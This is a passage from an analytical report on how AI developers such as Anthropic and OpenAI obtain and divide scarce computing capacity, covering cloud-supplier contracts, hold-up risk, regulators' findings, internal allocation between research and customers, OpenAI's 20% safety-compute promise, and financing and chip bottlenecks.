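The owner of Hart's power plant could build it at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. Anthropic similarly uses several kinds of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software assigns work to particular chips and cloud companies. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors this software took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic's engineers also have to keep the models running well on every type of chip, and they can't simply spread a large training run across whatever each supplier has free.

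Portable software reduces the cost of moving but not the price of capacity elsewhere. In the example above, cutting the cost of moving from $3 billion to $0.5 billion would reduce the developer's exposure from $4 billion to $1.5 billion in a normal market. In the shortage, it would fall only from $9 billion to $6.5 billion. To be safe in a shortage, a developer needs spare capacity reserved in advance. Klein and his colleagues predicted that publishers would pay for standby presses for the same reason, though this is wasteful for the economy as a whole. Some AI companies are now signing contracts for more capacity than they need, according to The Wall Street Journal.

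A right of first refusal is a compromise between exclusivity and a free choice of suppliers. A developer that wants new capacity must offer the business to its existing supplier first, and can go elsewhere if the supplier declines. This protects the developer when the supplier is short of chips, but it mainly protects the supplier, which keeps any business it wants. The developer also gets weaker offers from other cloud companies, which have little reason to prepare a serious bid if the existing supplier can take the deal.

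Another option is to give the supplier shares, so that it loses money when the developer suffers. A supplier that owns a fraction s of the developer gains from keeping the chips for itself only if

extra profit from keeping the chips > s × fall in the developer's value

where the extra profit is what remains after subtracting the rent it gives up. With a 25% stake, $1 billion of extra profit would justify any harm to the developer of less than $4 billion. Shares therefore discourage serious harm more than small delays. They also cost the developer's other owners part of the company.

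Finally, the developer can control the sites itself. Anthropic Direct is a partial step toward this, at a rent that Forlini puts at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Many of the chips Anthropic is leasing are TPUs, so it would still depend on Google's technology even without using Google's cloud.

Hart adds that buying a supplier gives its manager less reason to come up with new ideas. A mine manager who becomes an employee, for example, needs permission to try them and may not get the profits. This may help explain why cloud companies have bought minority stakes in developers instead of buying them outright, although competition law would also make a full purchase difficult.

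### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its "exclusive cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the two planned to develop new supercomputers together (Microsoft, 2019). Hart notes that a mine can pay a power plant in advance to locate next to it, as compensation for the bargaining power the mine will have later. The $1 billion can be seen as similar compensation to OpenAI. Microsoft also took a risk by building expensive machines to suit one small customer.

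Later agreements separated two kinds of exclusivity that press reports often confuse. One covers who supplies OpenAI with computing power, and the other covers where customers can buy its models, especially through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use them.

| Agreement | Who could supply OpenAI's computing power | Where OpenAI could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft is the preferred partner for selling them |
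| January 2023 | Microsoft only | API runs only on Azure |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI may build its own | API only on Azure |
| October 2025 | Any company | API only on Azure, most other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Any company, with Microsoft as "primary cloud partner" | Any cloud, but first on Azure |

Under the 2023 agreement, Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research, API and products, according to OpenAI (2023). The terms loosened in January 2025, on the day OpenAI joined the Stargate data center project. Microsoft (2025) said it now had a right of first refusal and had approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI also made a large new commitment to Azure.

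Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business lasted nine months. Microsoft gave it up in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's stake in OpenAI became about 27%. It also gained the right to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with expert-level ability across most fields, alone or with other partners, which gave it a larger use for its own chips. But if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power until OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived. Microsoft said these limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

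The remaining exclusivity caused the next dispute. Amazon and OpenAI reached a $50 billion agreement in February 2026, and in March Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over it, according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*. The Information reported that OpenAI's plan to sell its products on Amazon's cloud prompted talks with Microsoft on new terms, which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, negotiated personally (The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*).

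The terms Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026 were still in force in late October. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, but they appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. That exception affects only the order of release, although some coverage, including Windows Central's, gave the impression that OpenAI could use other clouds only when Microsoft couldn't provide what it needed. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

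#### What each side said about shortage

Relations became tense as OpenAI's need for computing power outgrew what Microsoft could supply, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, an Argentine report. In February 2025 Altman complained publicly that OpenAI was out of GPUs and would have to delay its GPT-4.5 model for most paying subscribers, though he didn't blame Microsoft. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, criticized the partnership more directly in a memo that leaked in April 2026, writing that it had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She was referring to where OpenAI could sell, not to a lack of chips.

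Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, explained on a call with investors in January 2026 how the company divided its new chips. They went first to Microsoft's own products, notably its Copilot assistants, then to its research and development teams, and the rest went to Azure's customers. She said Azure's growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the chips Microsoft installed over the previous two quarters. Azure actually grew 39%. "Above 40%" could mean 41% or 60%, so we can't tell from her remark how much cloud customers lost.

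This is a clear example of residual rights. Microsoft owned the chips, demand exceeded supply, and it served its own products first. This doesn't mean OpenAI received less than its contract promised. Microsoft presumably sets aside the capacity that customers have reserved before dividing the rest. Hood's order of priority probably most affected customers who wanted more than they had reserved, which at times included OpenAI.

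Microsoft and OpenAI now depend on each other. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI also owed it $7.2 billion for earlier business. The $10 billion combines cloud bills with OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, which are reportedly 20% of OpenAI's revenue, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24%. If Microsoft mistreated OpenAI, it could lose a major customer and part of its investment.

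Each renegotiation with Microsoft gave OpenAI more freedom, and OpenAI's bargaining position improved as more companies wanted its business. But Microsoft may also have been happy to let others take on some of the risk, because building the 30 GW that OpenAI wants would be a huge bet for one supplier to make on one customer. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft $250 billion of promised spending without requiring it to build everything OpenAI wanted.

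### Amazon and Google with Anthropic

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need computing power for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". It also warned that they could favor their products in pricing, placement and integration, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company selling shares has to disclose what might go wrong, and its lawyers have reason to list a lot, so these warnings aren't evidence that a supplier has done any of this.

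The prospectus also described a problem that more chips would not solve. Forlini reports that suppliers can learn about Anthropic's business and computing needs, and that this "could inform their competitive strategies". Because Anthropic orders capacity so far ahead, a cloud company that receives a large order knows something about the scale of Anthropic's plans well before the public.

Anthropic also depends on the three companies for sales. Their cloud customers can buy access to Claude through existing accounts. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. The cloud companies bill the customers, keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Fees to these and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Anthropic can move its models to other chips more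 easily than it can move those customers, who already have contracts and security approvals with their cloud company.

#### Whether the suppliers were short of chips or unwilling

*Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (RTTNews, October 2026) relayed reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the three companies increasingly saw it as a competitor. The reports cited a leaked draft prospectus. The two claims may be unrelated, because a supplier can run short of capacity without being hostile to its customer.

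Google was itself renting chips from SpaceX at the time, which is good evidence of a real shortage. But whether a supplier "can't" provide more depends on how much it keeps for itself, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, says Google keeps about half of its machine-learning capacity. Outsiders can't see which requests Google turned down, or why.

The suppliers' contracts suggest they were willing to sell Anthropic a lot of capacity. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose by about $10 billion between the September draft of the prospectus and the November version. A company trying to deny a rival capacity would be unlikely to keep signing larger agreements with it. However, these agreements run to 2033, and Google could still put its own products first during a shortage in 2026.

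Anthropic has also avoided relying on any one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In April it called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", but it has promised to spend more with Google over a shorter period. Its minimum commitments to the three together equal about 31% of its $900.9 billion total. Most of the rest goes to companies that don't sell competing AI models, such as Broadcom and the data center builders, although a small part may go to SpaceX.

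#### Whether shares align their interests

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Bloomberg calculates its economic stake at roughly 9%, and it also holds $6.2 billion of convertible notes. Google's stake is capped at 15%, according to Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). These stakes probably bring little formal control. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which have almost no voting rights.

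Amazon's 9% stake in Anthropic is large enough to influence Amazon's behavior because Anthropic is worth so much. At the $1 trillion valuation given in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the stake is worth about $90 billion. Suppose Amazon could earn an extra $1 billion by using some chips itself instead of renting them to Anthropic. By the formula above, it would lose money overall if this reduced Anthropic's value by more than about $11 billion, or 1.1%. Amazon would also lose fees on Claude sales and might push Anthropic to move more work to Google.

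Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it a good reason not to cause Anthropic visible harm, such as a long outage or a failed training run, but much less reason to avoid putting itself first in everyday choices. Giving Anthropic new chips a month late, or a less convenient block of racks, might slow Anthropic's work without lowering its value by anything close to 1.1%. The formula also leaves out what Amazon would gain if its own models won customers from Anthropic.

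These partnerships also concentrate risk. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI turns out to be less profitable than investors expect, TechCentral.ie reports: share prices would fall, companies would struggle to repay debts, and suppliers would not receive the revenue that customers had promised. Amazon and Google would be exposed as both shareholders in Anthropic and its suppliers, and would probably cut spending on new capacity just when Anthropic was finding it hardest to raise money elsewhere.

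### When a rival refuses to supply

Early in 2026 Amodei telephoned Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to look for more capacity. Meta debated giving Anthropic chips but decided against it for the time being, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. These people gave no reason for the decision. Meta may simply have needed the chips for its own models and advertising systems.

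Anthropic had no contract with Meta, so this wasn't a hold-up. It does show why an existing agreement is valuable in a shortage, because a company that owes a customer nothing can refuse. Anthropic's Tom Brown was more successful with Musk, whom he visited in late March to arrange the SpaceX deal. The deal's commercial terms were attractive enough to outweigh the rivalry.

Smaller developers buy from the same suppliers as Anthropic, but they lack the large orders and valuable shares that give a supplier a reason to treat them well. Cloud companies used to rent them clusters without long commitments, but now often want contracts of several years, with as much as 30% paid in advance and sometimes a guarantor. Some investment firms have started to reserve chips themselves and rent them to the startups they fund.

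### What competition authorities found

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents the agency had ordered the companies to provide. They found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers or rights to revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services.

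The staff found that the partnerships could harm competition by limiting other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers, making it more expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers, and giving the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The concerns about changing suppliers and about information closely match the hold-up theory and Anthropic's own warnings almost two years later. But the report was a study and didn't find that anyone had broken the law. Part of it is out of date because Microsoft has since lost its exclusivity.

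European authorities mainly asked whether the investors had gained control of the developers, which is what merger law covers. In June 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, though it planned further questions about the exclusivity terms. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, mainly because Anthropic's UK business was too small. That November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it ended its review of Microsoft and OpenAI, deciding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control.

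A supplier that owns the chips can favor itself in a shortage without controlling the developer, so the merger decisions do little to solve the hold-up problem. Regulators have since turned to the cloud market. In July 2025 a UK inquiry recommended that the competition authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud services should come under its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology platforms treat businesses that depend on them. Both inquiries covered cloud customers in general, who have long complained about the cost of changing suppliers. Anthropic told investors that its ties to the cloud companies had already attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

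## How does a developer divide its own capacity between training, research and customers?

A developer has to divide scarce chips among its own teams, much as a cloud company divides them among customers. The teams that run its products, build its next model and test new ideas can mostly use the same chips. Some sites, like Colossus 1, suit inference better than large training runs. But a big, uniform cluster can do all of this work, so using it to answer users leaves less time on it for research.

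### What each use returns, and when

Inference brings in money almost immediately. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. A final training run, which produces the version of a model that a developer releases, earns nothing until the model goes on sale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow about three months for this delay when they match a developer's spending to its models. An experiment may never earn anything, because many only show that an idea doesn't work.

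Rivals also get some of the benefit of a frontier developer's research. They can read its papers, train on its model's answers, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on that. Denain and Wu point out that a follower could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

Even so, a developer has to keep some chips for research, or its models fall behind and its customers leave. Extra use also often earns much less than the $7 average. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so extra use within the plan brings in nothing, and free users pay nothing. Extra demand is worth the most when it comes from businesses that pay for each use.

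Developers can sometimes use the same chips for customers and training, because customers need fewer chips at night. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Anthropic used most of its million Amazon Trainium 2 chips for inference, but gave some of them to training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day. If customers need all 100,000 chips of a cluster by day but only 60,000 for ten hours each night, the spare 40,000 provide 400,000 chip-hours a night, a sixth of the cluster's daily total. Restarting a run each evening takes only minutes. But a run that works only ten hours a day takes more than twice as long to finish, so this suits smaller jobs better than a flagship model.

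### How the spending divides

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from figures that OpenAI showed investors and that journalists then reported: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it put research spending for 2024 at $2 billion. Because Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI separated training from research, it combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

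Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of roughly $390 million. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of OpenAI's R&D spending. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

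The inputs are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D spending. If OpenAI was spreading its research cost over three years rather than two, final runs' share falls to about 8%, and if the $1 billion was the whole cost, it rises to 12%. The investor figures date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year. They presumably also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, in which case the full cost of serving those models was higher than $1.8 billion.

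An activity's share of spending can differ from its share of the calculations performed. Chips are idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results. If final runs reached 40% utilisation and everything else 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the operations with 10% of the spending.

Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D computing costs when they sold shares in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of those costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax spent only $141 million on R&D computing and Z.ai $216 million, against OpenAI's $5 billion, so the pattern holds over a wide range of sizes. MiniMax's share is consistent with followers needing fewer experiments, but Z.ai's is not. Without one family of video models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12%.

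More recent figures separate R&D from inference but don't show final runs.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | R&D | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% | Investor figures, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Roughly $17 billion | About half | About half | Reported figures, relayed by Epoch AI, which puts the total at about a third of the $50 billion planned for 2026 |
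| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | At least 51% | At most 49% | Company accounts and estimates by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | At least 66% | At most 34% | The same |

OpenAI's R&D budget grew in 2025 even though R&D's share of the total fell. Epoch AI puts the budget at a projected $9 billion for that year, but estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. Final runs may therefore have taken an even smaller part of OpenAI's R&D budget in 2025 than in 2024.

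The Anthropic rows are the most reliable in the table. They come from its prospectus, with some estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Between the two periods, spending on paying customers rose 2.3 times and R&D spending about five times. Anthropic was short of capacity for its customers during much of that year, but it doesn't appear to have held back research to serve them.

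The R&D line, however, includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is technically inference. Some training is also mostly inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores, so the chips spend much of their time running the model rather than changing it. A developer that moves chips from "inference" to "research" may have them doing almost the same work for a different purpose.

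### Who decides at Google

Google Brain gave each of its researchers credits to spend on chips in an internal market where the price rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), a Bloomberg story that quotes several former employees by name. This system suited small projects better than training runs that need tens of thousands of chips for months, since no individual could save up enough credits for one. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its other AI lab, whose managers directed research more closely.

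Individual researchers at Google still have a pool of chips, but it shrinks when the company trains a large model. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said that one such run in 2024 made the company pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work.

Even if final runs take only a tenth of R&D spending, each one uses a large part of the fleet for a short time. OpenAI, for example, had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, by Epoch AI's estimates. It therefore had perhaps 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was probably training GPT-4.5. A run on 63,000 chips would have occupied nearly a third of them, and researchers would notice the run far more than an annual average suggests.

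Dai left because he didn't think he could get enough computing power to improve how models understand images, and he founded Elorian to do that work. He said that researchers who want more chips often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. Tom McGrath, another former researcher, said people joined the big training run partly because they would otherwise have no chips. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little capacity to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. He left in 2024 and co-founded Reflection, now one of SpaceX's tenants. Post-training has since become a larger source of progress across the industry, which supports his view, although Google may have changed its allocation after he left.

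These people have all started or joined new companies, so they have reason to present their departures as good decisions. But their accounts agree, and Google hasn't denied the shortage. It told Bloomberg that it uses a "rigorous, ongoing process" to direct computing power to its most important priorities, balancing today's users against long-term research.

Even senior researchers can lose computing capacity to other projects. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind most language models. He became one of the leaders of Gemini. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*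 (Chang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that he would research methods of building models there. The timing suggests that the cut played a part, but the article doesn't quote Shazeer on his reasons.

The same article, citing unnamed people, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves computing power to projects he thinks are important. Brin can correct a slow committee this way, but teams then can't be sure of keeping the capacity it gave them. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until he took a chairman role in August 2026, has reportedly complained that long-term research gets too little computing power.

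Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that DeepMind's research and frontier models get first priority for the company's chips and that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" from cloud customers as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He didn't say how much revenue Google was forgoing or how much capacity it set aside for research.

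Both accounts can be true. DeepMind may have priority within Google while Gemini has priority within DeepMind, which leaves little computing capacity for a researcher whose project would not improve the next Gemini. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that every Google chip "has three suitors". Speculative projects are at a disadvantage when they compete with paying customers for those chips.

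### Anthropic's shortage

The Indian Express reported that the success of Claude Code forced Anthropic to limit free use and raise some prices in 2025. Demand grew even faster in early 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by May, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Anthropic said that the average developer using Claude Code was spending at least 20 hours a week with it. Someone who uses the tool that much needs far more computing than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, so demand for computing grew faster than the number of customers.

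The shortage contributed to frequent outages, and Anthropic rationed use of Claude. Free users ran through their allowances quickly. Paying subscribers had message caps, tighter limits at busy times, and limits on how long they could use Claude Code, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic used the busy-hour limits to move work to times when chips were idle, which makes some capacity available without new hardware. Alderson notes that this helps only to a limited extent when demand is growing so fast.

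Anthropic also limited how many tokens a minute developers could send to Claude from their own software. It raised those limits in May 2026, when it rented capacity from SpaceX. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* reports that the limit for Anthropic's Opus models rose from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000 for customers on the lowest tier, and from 2 million to 10 million for those on the highest. On the lowest tier, a program that had to read 30,000 tokens of code for each request could therefore make sixteen requests a minute instead of one.

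Anthropic handled the shortage mostly by rationing. It raised some prices, but it could have ended the shortage by raising them until demand fell to what it could serve. It probably chose rationing partly because customers who hit a limit may come back when the limit is raised, while those who leave over price may settle with OpenAI or Google. Rationing also falls hardest on free users and on subscribers who use far more than they pay for, who bring in the least revenue per chip.

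Anthropic could also have moved chips from research to customers. It told investors that it runs its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't tell how many chips it moved, if any. The rising R&D share suggests that any shift was small or brief.

Anthropic ended up paying more for compute, buying $5 billion of capacity on short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute spending for the period. This was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). SpaceX received nearly the same amount that quarter from Customer B, which is probably Anthropic, so much or all of the $5 billion may have gone to renting capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic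 still had more demand than it could serve and expected to use more short-term capacity in the near future.

### What OpenAI has held back

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called dividing up its chips "pain and suffering" on a podcast in October 2025, Business Insider reported. He said that Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, the head of applications, decide how much goes to research and how much to products. The heads of research then divide their share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips when a project ends.

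Altman has been unusually open about how OpenAI divides capacity among its customers. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5 increased demand, he published the company's priorities for the following months: paying ChatGPT subscribers first, then business customers up to the capacity already promised to them, then improvements for free users, and finally new business demand. He also told reporters that month that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity. OpenAI had a reason to emphasize the shortage, since it was raising money for data centers, but its earlier decisions were consistent with his claim. It had delayed GPT-4.5 for most subscribers in February and restricted its new image generator in March, when Altman said that demand was melting its GPUs.

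A lack of chips can also help to end a product. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, and a spokesperson mentioned growing demand for compute and a narrower company focus. Video takes a lot of computing for each user, and OpenAI was then concentrating on programming tools and business customers, so the shortage was probably one reason among several. A month later, in the memo about its lead over Anthropic that Tangermann describes, OpenAI told investors that "compute is now a product constraint".

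### Safety research and the 20% promise

Safety research needs chips for the same reasons as other research. To test whether a model deceives its users, or whether a new training method makes it more reliable, researchers have to run large models many times and sometimes retrain them. The work may prevent expensive failures, but it seldom brings in revenue that its supporters can cite when a committee allocates chips.

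In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

That wording tied the promise to OpenAI's capacity in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents in use at the end of that year, a fifth of which is about 21,000. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million, so 21,000 would have been 1.2% of the total. OpenAI may have counted capacity that suppliers had promised but not yet delivered. Even if that made the base five times as large, the promised amount would have been about 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

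Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said OpenAI had never explained whether the 20% would come in equal parts each year or mostly at the end. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports their main claim.

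Altman replied to Leike that "he's right we have a lot more to do" and did not dispute what he had said about computing power. In July 2024, after several US senators had asked about the promise, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement partly supports him, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it also introduced the 20% together with the new team, and Leike, who led that team, clearly expected more than he got. Altman and Kwon also now spoke of 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", without limiting this to what the company had secured by 2023. Read literally, that is a much larger promise, which at the end of 2025 would have meant about 350,000 H100-equivalents.

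OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check either version. Other developers offer no better information. Anthropic's accounts combine safety research with all other R&D in one total, and Google's statement about its allocation process contains no numbers.

A developer that publishes the share of its computing used for safety would need to define safety work before anyone could compare the figure with another company's. Many developers run a second, smaller model to check their main model's answers for dangerous content. If that check adds 10% to the computing used for inference, and inference takes half of all computing, the checks use about 5% of the total. A company that counted them as safety work would be a quarter of the way to 20% without giving its safety researchers any chips.

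## What holds up new capacity: money, chips, power or construction?

A developer can end this kind of rationing only by getting more capacity. A new site needs money, chips, electricity and a finished building, and it can't open until the last of these is ready. Spending more on the others doesn't open it any sooner, so extra chips bought for a site without a power supply would sit in storage.

### Money

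Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, The Information reports. OpenAI and Anthropic can't pay for that out of profits, so most of the money has to come from lenders and suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) contains the best-documented test of whether they will lend. In November 2025 Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American data centers, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced almost $50 billion of debt to this plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, months after the announcement but before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

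A company financed by Apollo and Blackstone received about $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders could choose among three kinds of loan.

| Loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom covers losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (A1) | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Senior (A2) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior (B) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

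The junior loans show that some investors will rely on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips alone, but they charge a high interest rate. Senior lenders have Broadcom's promise and are also repaid first, so Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap between the two rates as the most that the promise could be worth. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year.

The other $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, which Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the debt for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, one of the five, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks this partly reflects the risk of construction delays, so construction problems can also raise borrowing costs.

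Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The evidence supports this for a developer with a strong supplier behind it, but this kind of financing depends on how much risk the supplier can take. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first step in a plan for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, 20 GW of chips would need about $690 billion of debt. Broadcom's exposure in that deal was at most $29 billion, or 84% of the debt, and the same share of $690 billion would be $580 billion. The exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent, but a plan that large would still need more guarantors or lenders willing to take more risk.

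The cloud companies have less spare cash than they used to. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, according to another Epoch AI analysis, reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. These companies are still profitable, and all except Oracle hold large reserves, but the pace of building now depends more on investors' confidence.

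So far investors have kept paying. The Next Web reports that Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. But in an article introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. These three neoclouds have to raise a lot of money to buy chips and have no large older business to support them. Both views can be right, because a shortage of money would affect companies like these well before it affected Google.

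### Chips

An AI chip combines a processor, nearly always made by TSMC, with stacks of fast memory. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM, the type of memory in these stacks. Advanced packaging, much of which TSMC also does, mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a densely wired base. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips, and manufacturers can't respond quickly to a jump in orders because new factories take years to build.

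Memory was the clearest shortage in 2026. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that in May the investment bank Jefferies said tight supply had given the three memory suppliers unprecedented pricing power. That means memory was expensive, but it doesn't show that data centers stood empty for lack of it.

The rising price of renting an H100 is similarly ambiguous. The hourly price also covers the building and power supply, so it rises when chips, buildings or power are scarce. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips had been sold but were not yet running doesn't show which one is scarce either, because Epoch AI assumed the installation delay rather than observing it.

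By late 2026 some investors had begun to worry about a surplus of chips. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Chris Bryant of Bloomberg warned that AI companies could end up with more chips than working data centers to put them in. In December The Information described unsold Nvidia servers, which is consistent with his warning. Chip makers may not notice a surplus early because they can't easily tell how many data centers are really being built.

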